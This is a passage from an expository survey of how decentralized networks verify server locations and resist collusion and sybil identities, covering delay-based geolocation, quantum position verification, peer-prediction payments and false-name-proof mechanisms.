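On the internet, the main practical problem is that delay is a poor guide to distance. In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) found that a delay of 30 ms could correspond to a distance of about 400 to 1,500 km. Four of the five researchers also worked on Proof of Backhaul, the bandwidth test described earlier, and *BFT-PoLoc* likewise relies on challengers, some of whom may be corrupt.

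Each challenger first measures delays to places at known distances and records the longest distance for each delay. To test a server, she sends it many signed pings, keeps the fastest reply, and draws a circle around herself whose radius is the longest distance that delay allows. If an honest challenger's calibration is sound, her circle contains the server even if the server delays its replies.

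One circle doesn't narrow down the server's location much. If a challenger is 300 km from the claimed location and her circle has a radius of 400 km, the server can be at most 100 km beyond the claimed location in the direction away from her. In the opposite direction, it could be up to 700 km from the claimed location, on the far side of the challenger. Challengers on other sides of the claimed location have to rule that out.

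To allow for a share β of corrupt challengers, the protocol keeps every point that lies in at least a share 1 − β of the circles. It then reports the distance from the claimed location to the farthest remaining point, which Sheng and colleagues call the uncertainty. They prove that the server can't be farther from its claimed location than this distance if the share of corrupt challengers is below β.

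With 450 challengers, the uncertainty in a server's location was under 100 km for about 45% of honest servers and under 1,000 km for about 95%. A customer could therefore nearly always tell whether a server was in Frankfurt or New York, but often couldn't tell whether it was in Frankfurt or Amsterdam.

The proof doesn't require corrupt challengers to be spread out, but the protocol uses only challengers within a set distance of the claimed location. Sheng and colleagues assume that corrupt challengers are scattered at random. A company that bought up challengers around Frankfurt could exceed the limit on corrupt challengers there while controlling only a small share of the network.

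Without trusted servers, calibration is also open to attack, because challengers must measure delays to one another and may lie about where they are. In simulations, Sheng and colleagues let a fifth of 400 challengers claim to be twice as far away as they were. Discarding the measurements with the most distance per millisecond removed most of the effect of these false claims. But it also discarded some honest measurements, which made the circles too small, so Sheng and colleagues suggest enlarging the distances afterwards, by a factor of 1.2 in their example.

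*GoAT* (Maram, Bentov and colleagues, 2021) locates a file instead of a server. Storage networks need copies in different places because one accident can destroy all the copies on a single disk. The provider has to show that it can retrieve the file, and existing public timestamp servers act as the observers. The method tolerates some dishonest servers in each area. An early version of the paper reported that the method could place a file within a circle of 1,000 km radius. A later version reduced the radius to 500 km, which is enough to show that copies are on different continents.

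Neither system is designed to reward honesty. GoAT's timestamp servers already exist for other purposes, which may make their operators harder to bribe, but those operators also have no stake in getting a file's location right.

### Paying operators to spread out

Many blockchain operators run their machines near internet hubs such as Frankfurt, where good connections help them earn more. Roeschlin and colleagues want to pay operators to set up in neglected regions, but the payment also gives operators a reason to fake a remote location.

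In their scheme, each operator pays a deposit d. She gets it back with a reward r unless the system catches her lying, and she gets a bonus g if she claims to be in a neglected region. If the system catches liars with probability p and never accuses honest operators, an operator outside those regions earns r by being honest and (1 − p)(r + g) − pd on average by lying. Honesty is at least as good if

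g ≤ (r + d) × p/(1 − p)

With a $10 reward and a $100 deposit, the bonus can be up to $440 if the system catches 80% of liars, but only $73 if it catches 40%. False accusations also lower the limit. If the system catches 80% of liars but also flags 5% of honest operators, the limit falls to about $412.

The operators time one another, and each must commit to a location before the tests but reveals it only when she publishes her results. This makes it harder to skip the tests and calculate plausible times, although an internet address can reveal a rough location. A program compares the reported times with a map of known network delays and flags anyone involved in at least k mismatches. Each mismatch counts against both operators, so someone who makes up many readings is likely to be flagged herself.

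This map shows network delays instead of geography, so it can account for detours such as undersea cables, but it needs a substitute for the convex hull. Roeschlin and colleagues use a *geodetic set*, a group of nodes such that every node in the network lies on a shortest route between two members of the group. They prove that if observers occupy all these positions, no node elsewhere can fake another location on its own.

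The result also requires shortest routes to be unique. In a ring of four nodes with equal delays and observers at two opposite nodes, every node lies on a shortest route between the observers. But the other two nodes are equally far from both observers, so the observers can't distinguish a source at one from a source at the other. Exact ties are unlikely with real delays, though near ties would make sources hard to distinguish once there is noise.

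Roeschlin and colleagues ran simulations on two sets of real internet measurements. One covers 132 hosts, with a longest delay of 257 ms (between Beijing and Seattle), and the other covers 152 hosts, with a longest delay of 399 ms (between Cape Town and Christchurch). The geodetic set of the 132-host network contains 54 hosts. With observers at all 54, a lone liar could not fake any other location. When random hosts replaced more than half of the 54, the longest undetectable lie grew substantially.

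The researchers also compared three ways of placing a smaller number of observers. Observers along the edge of the hull did better than randomly placed ones, and observers spread across its whole area did better still in most cases. So it helps to have observers close to the places a liar might claim, as well as surrounding the source.

A liar colluding with two others could move farther undetected than one acting alone, and the distance grew with the number of colluders. To avoid false accusations, k had to exceed the number of liars, but a larger k let more of them escape. Adding honest operators improved detection. In a test with 30 operators, five of them lying, allowing for 10% noise in the delays reduced detection by less than 5%.

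Helpers near a liar's true location made little difference, but helpers near her claimed location made her harder to catch, because they could report the short delays she could not produce herself. A network that pays people to observe in neglected regions may therefore attract helpers to the places where they are most useful to liars.

### One source in several places

A company can defeat these geometric checks by using machines in several places. Roeschlin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an operator doesn't share her cryptographic keys across locations, but a company could copy its server's key onto three cheap machines and put one next to each observer. Each machine would wait as long as the claimed location requires and then reply.

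In the earlier example, machines at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6) would let the company claim any location on the map, wherever its server really was. The proof no longer applies because the three readings don't come from a single point. If the designer includes this trick in the feasible sets, those sets all overlap, and no payment rule can make honesty strictly best.

Sending a different challenge from each side and asking for an answer that depends on all of them isn't enough to stop attackers in several places. Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that no exchange of ordinary messages can verify a location against such attackers if the source has no secret that the attackers lack and nothing limits the attackers' resources. This is true even if all the observers are honest, however many there are.

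Suppose two honest observers are 600 km apart and a server claims to be halfway between them. At time zero, each observer sends a challenge at the speed of light. Both challenges would reach the midpoint at 1 ms, and an answer based on both would return to the observers at 2 ms.

Two attackers, each 150 km from a different observer, can answer just as quickly with nobody at the midpoint. Each copies the nearby observer's challenge at 0.5 ms and forwards it to the other attacker, 300 km away. Both attackers have both challenges at 1.5 ms, so each can calculate the answer and deliver it to the nearby observer at exactly 2 ms.

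Chandran and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a limit on how much information attackers can store. The observers send bursts of data too large for attackers to keep or pass on in full. Another option is to lock a secret key inside hardware at the claimed location, but this fails if someone extracts or copies the key.

### Using particles that nobody can copy

The attack depends on copying the challenges, but no one can copy an unknown quantum state. If one observer sends a photon and the challenges determine how to measure it, only one attacker can have the photon. In the example above, the attacker who has it learns both challenges at 1.5 ms, measures the photon, and gets the result to her nearby observer on time. The result can't reach the observer on the far side until 3 ms, which is a millisecond late.

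Attackers can still win if they prepare enough *entanglement*, a link between distant particles that makes measurements on them more closely related than any prearranged plan could. According to *A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks* (2022), secure verification from a distance is impossible without further assumptions, with or without quantum communication. That paper's protocol uses one quantum particle and ordinary messages, and it resists attackers who control several particles. Unruh's protocol in *Quantum position verification in the random oracle model* needs no limit on entanglement, but it assumes an idealised hash function whose outputs behave as if they were random.

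In November 2026, *Nature* published an experiment that doesn't require trust in the quantum equipment. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, set up two honest observers, or verifiers, 195 metres apart, on either side of the station they wanted to locate. Equipment at one verifier produced pairs of entangled photons, kept one photon from each pair and sent the other to the station. Each verifier also sent the station a random bit. The station measured its photon at one of two angles, depending on whether the two bits matched, and sent the result to both verifiers.

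Over millions of trials, the verifiers check whether the station's results are more strongly correlated with their own than prearranged answers could be. This is a Bell test. It depends only on the recorded choices, results and times, so attackers could not fake a pass even if they had built the photon source. To answer both verifiers on time, two separate attackers would both need to be strongly correlated in this way with the same photon, which quantum physics rules out.

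Kavuri and colleagues ran two versions of the test, both designed to give attackers at most a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing.

| Entanglement that attackers may share beforehand | Trials per run | Time per run | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 million | 2 minutes | 224 of 232 |
| a very small amount | 60 million | 4 minutes | 102 of 103 |

A test with ordinary messages can show only that someone is somewhere on the line between the verifiers. The quantum test narrowed this range by a factor of 2.47, to about 79 metres. It reduced the volume that could contain the station by a factor of 4.5, compared with an ordinary test with the same equipment delays. Faster equipment could shorten a run to about a second and make the region smaller.

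The "very small amount" in the table is a severe restriction. By the measure Kavuri and colleagues use, it is 1/250 of the entanglement their photon source was designed to supply in each trial. Attackers with two pairs of particles as entangled as the source's output could break the version the researchers tested. Longer challenges would make the test harder to break. The researchers calculate that if each verifier sent 999 bits instead of one, attackers with fewer than eight quantum bits would need more than 120 operations.

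NIST (2026), the US standards institute where the experiment took place, announced that quantum physics can verify a person's location. But passing the test shows only that someone or something made a quantum measurement in the target region. To pass, a person or a server in Frankfurt would need a suitable photon detector on site.

The guarantee also depends on secure verifier laboratories, accurate clocks and honest records. The quantum test could stop a company from using machines near the verifiers to fake a location, but not from paying a verifier to falsify the results.

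## What happens when observers collude with the source

A company can pay an observer to report a distance shorter than the true one, which it can't achieve by delaying its replies. As the source, the company then controls some of the reports as well as the signals.

Milionis and colleagues define collusion resistance with respect to a given set C of observers who coordinate with the source, while the others stay honest. A mechanism is *C-collusion-resistant* if, whatever the members of C report, the source earns strictly more by reporting its true value than by reporting any other.

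### Taking away the coalition's signals

Whether such a mechanism exists depends on what the honest observers see. For each value x, removing the coalition's signals from the distributions in L_x leaves a set of marginal distributions over the other observers' signals. According to the lemma of Milionis and colleagues, a C-collusion-resistant mechanism exists if and only if no two of these sets overlap.

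In the earlier example, one server fails each test independently half the time and the other is completely offline half the time. If three observers test at the same moment and one colludes, the other two can still tell the servers apart by combining their results. If two collude, the remaining observer sees a 50% pass rate with either server, so the reduced sets overlap.

The proof that overlap makes truthful elicitation impossible adds one step to the earlier proof. If x₁ and x₂ can produce the same signals for the honest observers, the source can dictate the coalition's reports so that they are also the same in both cases. The source's own claim is then the only input to the mechanism that can depend on which value is true, so the earlier contradiction follows.

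In the other direction, the designer excludes the coalition, asking its members for no reports and paying them nothing, and runs the cross-checking mechanism with everyone else. This requires at least two remaining observers, whose signals must still be informative about each other. In the earlier example where a third reading is "high" exactly when two coin flips differ, removing any one observer leaves two independent readings, so the remaining observers lose their strict incentive to be honest.

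This half of the proof also has a more serious gap. Suppose four observers stand at the corners of a square, where one unit is again 100 km, and the source can be anywhere inside. The observer at (6,6) colludes with a source at (4,4) that claims to be at (5,5).

| Observer | True distance, from (4,4) | Claimed distance, from (5,5) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 5.66 | 7.07 |
| (6,0) | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| (0,6) | 4.47 | 5.10 |
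| (6,6), colluding | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The source delays its replies to the three honest observers, and the fourth reports 1.41, so every report fits the claim. But the lemma implies that leaving out the fourth observer is enough to protect the designer. With all four observers, each feasible set contains only the true distances. Three observers who aren't in a line never have the same three distances to two different places, so the reduced sets don't overlap.

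The proof does not cover signals that fit no value. With the fourth observer's true reading included, the source's delays match no location, so they belong to no feasible set, but the model still allows the source to choose them. Without that reading, the other three fit (5,5) exactly. The designer can repair the lemma by redefining the feasible sets for the honest observers alone and including everything the source can show them that fits some value. The sets for (4,4) and (5,5) then correctly overlap.

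### Which coalitions are possible

The paper's abstract concludes that there are "generally no collusion-resistant mechanisms" in the settings it considers, but the lemma is less sweeping. If C, the set of colluding observers, is empty, the cross-checking mechanism works as before. If C includes every observer, no honest signals remain to distinguish one value from another, so no payment rule can work. Between these extremes, whether a payment rule can work depends on which observers are outside C.

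So "generally" refers to the coalitions that a designer can't rule out. If anyone can join the network, she can't rule out a coalition of all the observers, who may even be identities that the source created. A network does much better if several of its observers are known to be independent. To check a location, for example, it needs only enough of these independent observers to surround the claimed place.

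However, surrounding a place with the minimum number of observers leaves no margin for collusion. If three observers form a triangle around Frankfurt and one colludes, the hull of the other two is just the line between them.

### The source's pay and the coalition's pay

The definition covers only the source's own payment. Suppose a source loses 20 cents by falsely claiming to be in Frankfurt, but the network pays two colluding observers 50 cents each whenever a source makes that claim. The mechanism can satisfy the definition even though the lie earns the three of them 80 cents more in total, and the observers can compensate the source for its loss.

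The construction in the proof avoids this problem because it pays the coalition nothing. A designer who doesn't know which observers are colluding can at least make observers' fees independent of the source's claim. Observers may still collect fees without doing any tests, but that costs the designer money without giving the source a reason to lie.

The definition is too strict in another respect. In the example of the two unreliable servers, suppose that one observer is honest, the other colludes, and neither owner can interfere with the tests. The reduced sets overlap, so no mechanism meets the definition. But the designer can offer the coalition a bet. If the source says that its server goes completely offline, the colluding observer must predict the honest observer's result, and the coalition receives $1 if she is right and pays $2 if she is wrong. If the source says that its server fails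 tests independently, the coalition gets nothing.

With the server that goes offline, the colluding observer can infer the honest observer's result from her own test, so the coalition earns $1 by telling the truth. With the other server, her test gives her no information about that result, and the false claim would lose 50 cents on average. The coalition as a whole is strictly better off being honest in both cases. The definition rejects this bet because it requires the source to prefer the truth even when its partner makes a useless prediction, which a partner trying to maximise the coalition's total earnings would not make.

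### Colluders whom nobody can name

The lemma also assumes that everyone, including the designer, knows who is in C. Usually the designer can at best guess how many observers might collude. In *Robust Coalitional Implementation*, Guo and Yannelis (2020) study a general version of this problem, in which the designer wants a rule that works whichever coalitions form and whatever people believe. They find that this requirement severely restricts what she can achieve. Knowing which coalitions can form may help her. The possibility of coalitions can also be useful, since a group may leave a bad equilibrium that nobody would leave on their own.

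With exact location readings, the designer doesn't need to know which observers are colluding. Suppose she pays the source only if every observer's report fits its claim, and up to k of the n observers collude by reporting whatever distance the claim requires. A false claim succeeds only if the source is at least as near to every honest observer as the claimed location is. The hull argument from the previous section rules this out when the claimed location lies in the hull of the honest observers. If it lies outside, a source slightly closer to the hull can fake the claim by delaying its replies. A claim is therefore safe against any k colluders exactly when it lies in the hull of every group of n − k observers.

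A simpler test is to count observers in closed half-planes. A closed half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line, plus the line itself. The claim is safe if and only if every closed half-plane that contains the claimed location contains at least k + 1 observers.

To see why, suppose one of these half-planes contains k observers or fewer. If they all collude, every honest observer is on the other side of the line, and so is the hull of the honest observers. The claim is then unsafe. Conversely, if the claimed location is outside the honest observers' hull, someone can draw a line through it with all the honest observers strictly on one side. The half-plane on the other side contains only colluders, so it contains at most k observers. (Statisticians call the smallest of these counts the Tukey depth of the location.)

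Six observers at the corners of a regular hexagon protect its centre against two colluders, because any closed half-plane containing the centre contains at least three corners. Three colluders can defeat the rule there only if they occupy consecutive corners, as six of the 20 possible groups of three do. With any other group, the centre is still in the hull of the remaining observers. A source that wants to fake a particular location should therefore recruit observers on one side of it.

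The hexagon protects the middle third of its area against one colluder, but only its exact centre against two. A regular polygon of twelve observers would protect just over half of its area against two colluders.

Measurement error also matters more when observers collude. If two neighbouring corners of the hexagon collude, the centre lies on the edge of the remaining observers' hull, where a lie can go undetected because of small errors. With corners 500 km from the centre, a source 50 km from the centre can pass as being there if it can shorten two readings by 2.5 km, or about 0.025 ms of round-trip time.

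### The price of unanimity

If the source is paid only when every report fits, any single observer can block payment to an honest source. A competitor might do this to harm the source, or an observer might demand a share of the payment in return for reporting correctly.

The designer could accept a claim when up to k reports don't fit it, but this tolerance also helps a liar. If k colluders report what a false claim requires, the designer will accept it even when k honest observers contradict it. Each closed half-plane around the claim must therefore contain at least 2k + 1 observers, which is more than the k colluders and the k reports that the designer ignores combined. The hexagon's centre has only three, so it withstands one hostile observer instead of two.

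You can always draw a line through a place where no observer stands so that at least half of the observers are on one side. This sets a minimum number of observers, which a regular polygon of observers achieves at its centre.

| Hostile observers | Observers needed if every report must fit | Observers needed if the rule also tolerates as many vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 22 |

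So unanimity can protect a location only if fewer than half of the observers are hostile. A rule that tolerates vetoes can protect it only if fewer than a quarter are. The same claims are safe under unanimity whether or not the designer knows who the colluders are, because she would need the hull condition for each possible coalition anyway. If she did know, she could ignore those observers and so remove their vetoes.

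### Collusion among observers alone

Most research on collusion in peer prediction does not consider collusion with the source. For example, *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) considers customers who review a product of fixed quality and might coordinate their reviews to earn more.

In one example, 80% of plumbers are good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%. A reviewer's report is compared with one other review, and she earns $1.54 if both are positive, $2.62 if both are negative and nothing if they differ. If the other reviewer is honest, honesty earns at least $1 more on average than lying. But honest reviewers average about $1.40 each, while two reviewers who agree to always complain earn $2.62 each.

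Comparing each report with three others solves this problem. A negative report earns money if exactly one of the other three is positive, and a positive report earns money if exactly two are, so unanimous reviews earn nothing. With the plumbers' numbers, payments of about $12.40 and $6.30 are enough to keep the $1 margin and prevent everyone from swapping "good" and "bad". Honest reviewers then average about $1.80. Adding a tiny payment for disagreeing with three unanimous reports gives each reviewer a reason to deviate when the others all agree.

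Jurca and Faltings show that this requires at least four reports. The designer needs two different counts of positive reports among the other reports, one to reward a negative review and one to reward a positive review, and neither count can be zero or all of them. With three reports in total, each review has only two others to be compared with, so the only count available is one.

They sort cases by who colludes, whether the colluders can follow different strategies, and whether they can pay each other.

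| Who colludes | Same strategy, no side payments | Different strategies, no side payments | Different strategies and side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Honesty can be the only equilibrium in which all follow the same fixed strategy | Other equilibria always exist, but the designer can ensure that none makes everyone better off | No payment rule works |
| Some people | Simulations always found a suitable rule, but there is no general proof | Honesty can be the colluders' only equilibrium | One honest report is enough, though it can be very expensive |

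When everyone colludes with different strategies, the result in the table holds only if the reviewers agree on their plans before they see the product. If they compare experiences afterwards, strict incentives disappear. A reviewer who knows what all the others will report faces the same possible payments whether her own experience was good or bad, so the same report is best in both cases.

A designer may want honesty to be each colluder's best strategy whatever the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings prove that this is impossible if more than half of the reviewers collude. In more than 95% of 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 reviewers, there were payments that resisted collusion by half of the group (rounded down). This protection cost little as long as less than a third of the reviewers colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that.

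The most surprising entry in the table requires only one honest report. It covers one person who controls all the other reports and wants to maximise their total payment. The rule treats the number of positive reports she submits as a forecast of the honest review, and sets the payments so that they add up to a proper score for this forecast. If she has seen five good experiences and two bad ones, reporting exactly that gives the best forecast.

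This argument fails if the source joins the coalition. If the plumber submits the other reviews and can recognise the honest customer, he can do an unusually good job for her and report that everyone else was happy too, which makes his forecast very accurate. In the reviewers' problem, one honest report is useful because nobody can tamper with what the honest reviewer sees, but a location needs enough honest observers to surround it because the source can tamper with every reading.

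Jurca and Faltings must also assume that the designer knows how many people collude. A rule that stops a large group may fail against a smaller one, which has seen fewer signals and so has less accurate beliefs about the honest reports. Jurca and Faltings expect this to matter little in practice, since the smaller group's lie would be unprofitable if the group had more information.

### How large a group has to be

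Strict equilibrium covers only deviations by one person, while many older definitions of group stability cover deviations by groups of any size. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, ask how large a group must be before its members can benefit from colluding. In a *k-strong equilibrium*, no group of k or fewer people can change its strategies so that at least one member gains and none loses.

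In an example of the peer-prediction method with two signals, 100 people each see "high" with probability 2/3. Someone who sees "high" believes a peer saw "high" with probability 0.8, and someone who sees "low" believes a peer saw "low" with probability 0.6. The quadratic rule scores each report against the other 99, and each person is paid the average score.

If everyone is honest, each person expects 0.627. Colluders who always say "high" earn 0.92 from each comparison with one another but only 0.52 on average from each comparison with an honest person. With k colluders, each member therefore earns

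0.52 + 0.40 × (k − 1)/99

This exceeds 0.627 once k reaches 28. Groups of 27 or fewer can't profit from colluding, even with a more complicated plan. With the logarithmic rule, the smallest profitable group has 29 members. Multiplying every payment by the same factor changes neither number.

This calculation assumes that members judge the plan before they see their signals. A member who then sees "low" has more reason to back out, because her honest report would earn 0.52, while saying "high" earns only 0.2 on average against an honest person. If every member must find the plan acceptable whatever signal she sees, the smallest profitable group has 45 members.

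The thresholds also depend on colluders not sharing their signals, for example because a website gives them only 30 seconds to respond. Han and colleagues note that when colluders can pool what they know, a group of fixed size can profit from lying however many honest people there are. A source that colludes knows the true value and the distribution it has chosen, and it can tell its partners both. A group of reviewers too small to profit from colluding on its own may therefore still profit from colluding with the source.

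### Deals that colluders have to enforce

Economists also ask how colluders make each other keep to their agreement. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) treats the coalition as facing its own mechanism design problem, because its members have private information and may lie to one another as well as to the designer.

In their model, a third party with no private information offers the colluders a *side contract*. If anyone refuses, they all respond to the official mechanism separately. If everyone accepts, they tell the third party what they know. To maximise their total gain, it then tells them what to report and arranges payments among them that add up to zero.

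Collusion is difficult because the colluders have private information. For instance, a bidder who could sell at a low price may exaggerate her costs to get a larger share of the cartel's profits. The coalition has to pay its members to be honest, and the designer can exploit this expense.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) applies the model to two people who may value a public project highly or not. When their valuations are independent, the designer can prevent collusion without loss. When the valuations are correlated, she would do better if she could forbid collusion, because she could then use each person's report to check the other's. Because the two can make a side contract, she has to distort the size of the project.

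Che and Kim (2006) show in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* that a designer can neutralise collusion in many more cases by "selling the firm" to the coalition. In their example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that supplier knows it. In an auction where the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

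Instead, the buyer can pay a fixed 2/3 to the higher bidder, who must then pay the lower bidder its bid to do the job. The buyer pays 2/3 whatever the two suppliers agree. They share what is left after the cost of the job, so they want the cheaper supplier to do it, which was the aim of the buyer's original auction.

Che and Kim prove that this approach works generally when people's private information is independent. When the information is correlated, it works for almost all probability distributions if there are at least three people, except when there are exactly three people with two possible types each. It usually fails with two people, which agrees with Laffont and Martimort's result.

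When only some people collude, the coalition might profit at the expense of the outsiders, so the designer has to protect them too. Che and Kim's method does this if the designer knows at least two members of the coalition, the outsiders have reason to be honest whatever the others report, and everyone's information is independent. Their *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) also lets bidders collude about whether to take part. The seller can still do as well as she would without collusion if, for example, at least one bidder is outside the coalition.

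These results don't solve the customer's problem with the server. An observer's signal is useful as a check only because it is correlated with other signals, and Che and Kim's method for partial coalitions doesn't extend to correlated information. More fundamentally, the benefit to Che and Kim's buyer depends on what she receives, not on the suppliers' private information, so she can fix her profit in advance, whatever they tell her. The customer wants to know where the server is, and selling the coalition the right to name a location for a fixed price would secure her revenue without telling her that.

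Side contracts are also likely to be easier to enforce in decentralized networks than in ordinary cartels. Laffont and Martimort call their assumption that side contracts are enforceable a shortcut, since no court would uphold such a deal. Milionis and colleagues point out that a blockchain program can bind colluders to their agreement and make the payments automatically. The colluders might still lie to each other about what they know, but a source that owns its observers doesn't have that problem.

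## When the source creates its own observers

A company that can register as an observer itself doesn't have to bribe other observers. Milionis and colleagues note that DePIN networks generally let anyone join, so one company can sign up as the source and again as ten or a thousand observers. These sybils remove any limit on the size of the coalition. The hexagon of observers in the previous section protected its centre against two colluders, but it can't protect against a company that has registered as all six observers.

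The coalition lemma implies that no payment rule can work in that extreme case, and a direct argument shows the same. One party submits all the reports and chooses the ones that earn the most in total. The true location affects the payment only through those reports, so the same reports are best wherever the server is. Telling the truth therefore can't be strictly best for two different server locations.

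Milionis and colleagues describe their impossibility result as the first formal treatment of self-dealing. They conclude that networks must deal with it outside the payment rule, by restricting who can join, trusting someone, or both. They limit the claim to mechanisms that don't use prior beliefs about the source, but the limit seems unnecessary, because a designer who knows the frequency of each location still has only the company's own reports as evidence. The one exception, described earlier, is when a false claim makes the source lose something besides the payment.

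Self-dealing is also profitable. In the earlier example where the observers always said "high", the cross-checking mechanism paid the source 2 and each observer 1. A company with 100 sybils that always say "high" collects 102 in total, even if it owns no servers. If the observers can choose the free factor c described earlier, the total has no upper limit.

A source that poses as its own customer creates the same problem. Suppose a network adds $1 in tokens for every hour of service that a provider and a customer both confirm, and the customer pays the provider 60 cents. A provider who is also the customer can confirm an hour of service that never took place, pay herself the 60 cents, and keep the dollar.

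### Honest observers among false ones

Sybils are less powerful if some observers are honest and the source earns its fee only when every report fits its claim. Three honest observers around Frankfurt will expose a server that falsely claims to be there, even if a thousand sybils confirm the claim. But the designer can no longer check that a place is safe by counting the observers on each side of it, because she doesn't know how many are sybils.

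Open entry also lets anyone, including a competitor of the source, obtain the veto described in the previous section. In the cross-checking mechanism, an entrant who names the wrong value removes the agreement bonus from the source and every observer.

Tolerating a few mismatches doesn't solve this. If the designer ignores up to five mismatches, the competitor can create six identities. If she ignores mismatches from up to 10% of observers, the source can add sybils until the honest observers fall within that limit. Thirty honest observers who all contradict a claim make up only 10% of the total once the source has added 270 sybils.

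*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) describes a similar theorem about groups that vote on which objects to adopt. If a rule treats all voters alike and all objects alike, respects unanimous votes, and gives nobody a reason to lie or to vote under extra names, then either a single vote is enough to adopt an object or every voter can veto it. With any threshold in between, someone who is one vote short can create another voter. For location claims, accepting a single confirmation would be useless because the source can supply it, so only the veto is left.

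Many networks ask a few randomly chosen observers instead of all of them, which makes sybils far more useful to the source. With 100 honest observers and 900 sybils, three independent draws all pick sybils with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. If two confirmations out of three are enough, the source succeeds about 97% of the time.

Larger committees help until the source adds more sybils. The table gives the probability that a committee contains no honest observers when the network has 100 honest observers.

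| Sybils | Committee of 3 | Committee of 10 | Committee of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 900 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 9,900 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

About 7,200 sybils would give the source an even chance of filling all 50 seats.

These figures are too optimistic for location claims, because only honest observers who are nearer to the claimed place than to the true one can expose a false claim. If half of the honest observers are nearer to the true place and there are 900 sybils, each committee seat has a 0.95 probability of going to someone who cannot expose the lie. The lie then survives a committee of three 86% of the time and a committee of 50 about 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the table for a committee of 50.

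Sybils can also change what the other observers want to report. In the first peer-prediction example, two observers tested a connection and the quadratic rule scored each against the other. Suppose the network pairs observers at random and all the sybils say "high" without running a test. Once they make up more than about 26% of an observer's possible partners, she earns more by always saying "high" than by reporting honestly. At 90%, she averages 0.45 points by reporting honestly and 0.76 by always saying "high".

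Each sybil earns the same 0.76 points. At 77 cents a point, roughly the price needed to make a ten-cent test worthwhile, the owner of 900 sybils collects about $526 a round. Someone who has never met the source and doesn't care what the network concludes about the connection could do it just for the fees.

A fixed budget limits the network's loss but not the incentive to create sybils. If $10 is split equally among observer identities and three belong to others, a participant earns $2.50 with one identity, $4 with two and $7.50 with nine. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna suggest shrinking the total as more identities appear, which they call "pie shrinking with crowding".

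The total paid to observers must fall very fast as more of them join. If identities are free and all observers receive the same fee, an observer must not earn more by adding a second identity, so each arrival must cut the fee by at least half. A network that offers a lone observer $10 can therefore offer ten observers at most 2 cents each, which is a poor way to attract the independent observers it needs.

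### Telling identities apart

The designer could avoid these problems if she knew which identities belonged to the same owner. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is for a computer to work this out when it knows others only through their messages. The model favors honest computers, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. But no central authority vouches for anyone, so a computer must either test newcomers itself or rely on those it has already accepted.

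A direct test asks each identity to do something that one machine couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proves two limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the system admits can present ρ identities. The test must be easy enough for the weakest machine, so the attacker can pass it ρ times.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, even a single machine can present any number of identities, because it can pass one test and then reuse its resources for the next.

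Vouching has limits too. Suppose a computer accepts anyone for whom ten accepted identities vouch. An attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as she likes. If the honest computers run their tests at different times, one weak machine can also present a different identity to each group of ten. With 100 honest computers, it gets ten identities with enough vouchers.

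Douceur concludes that a large system without an authority can't realistically meet the conditions for keeping sybils out. Participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test everyone else simultaneously. The number of vouchers required to accept an identity would also have to exceed the number of attackers in the whole system.

These results are about identity and don't involve payments. They also concern whether machines are distinct, while a customer who wants independent observers cares about who owns them. One company could own ten real machines in ten cities, and they would pass any test of distinctness. A location network also can't simply use its own tests to show that its observers are in different places, because those tests depend on reports from other observers.

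### Reputation and records of work

If the designer can't identify sybils, she could give more weight to observers with a good reputation. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied this approach in 2005, representing a community as a network of who trusts whom. A reputation function turns this network into a score for each member. As Traupman explains, a function is symmetric if relabelling the members doesn't change anyone's score. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric reputation function is sybil-proof, but some asymmetric ones are.

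The idea of the proof is that an attacker can copy the whole community. She creates a false twin of every member and links the twins exactly as the originals are linked. A function that looks only at the pattern of links must score each twin the same as its original, so the attacker now owns a copy of the most trusted member. (The result excludes functions that give everyone the same score.)

An asymmetric function can avoid this by measuring trust from a chosen starting point. For example, it can treat links as pipes and score each member by how much trust can flow to her from one member known to be honest. If honest members trust only the attacker's original identity, any trust that reaches her sybils must pass through that identity, so no sybil can score higher than it does. But someone still has to choose the starting point, and the links alone don't reveal which members are honest.

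This protection stops an attacker from giving any one identity a better score, but a thousand sybils might each have a score as good as hers. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, show why that matters in systems where people do work for each other, such as file-sharing networks. Participants tell a centre what work they have done and received, but the centre can't check these reports. An accounting mechanism turns the reports into scores, and each participant works for whichever requester has the highest score.

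A system like this works better if trust is transitive, so that once Bob has helped Ann, she will help people who have helped Bob. In the strong version, once Bob has done enough for Ann, she helps everyone he vouches for, however many there are. Seuken and Parkes prove that any accounting mechanism with this property is vulnerable to what they call strongly beneficial sybil attacks. They assume that members with no record of work don't affect other people's scores and that scores don't depend on names.

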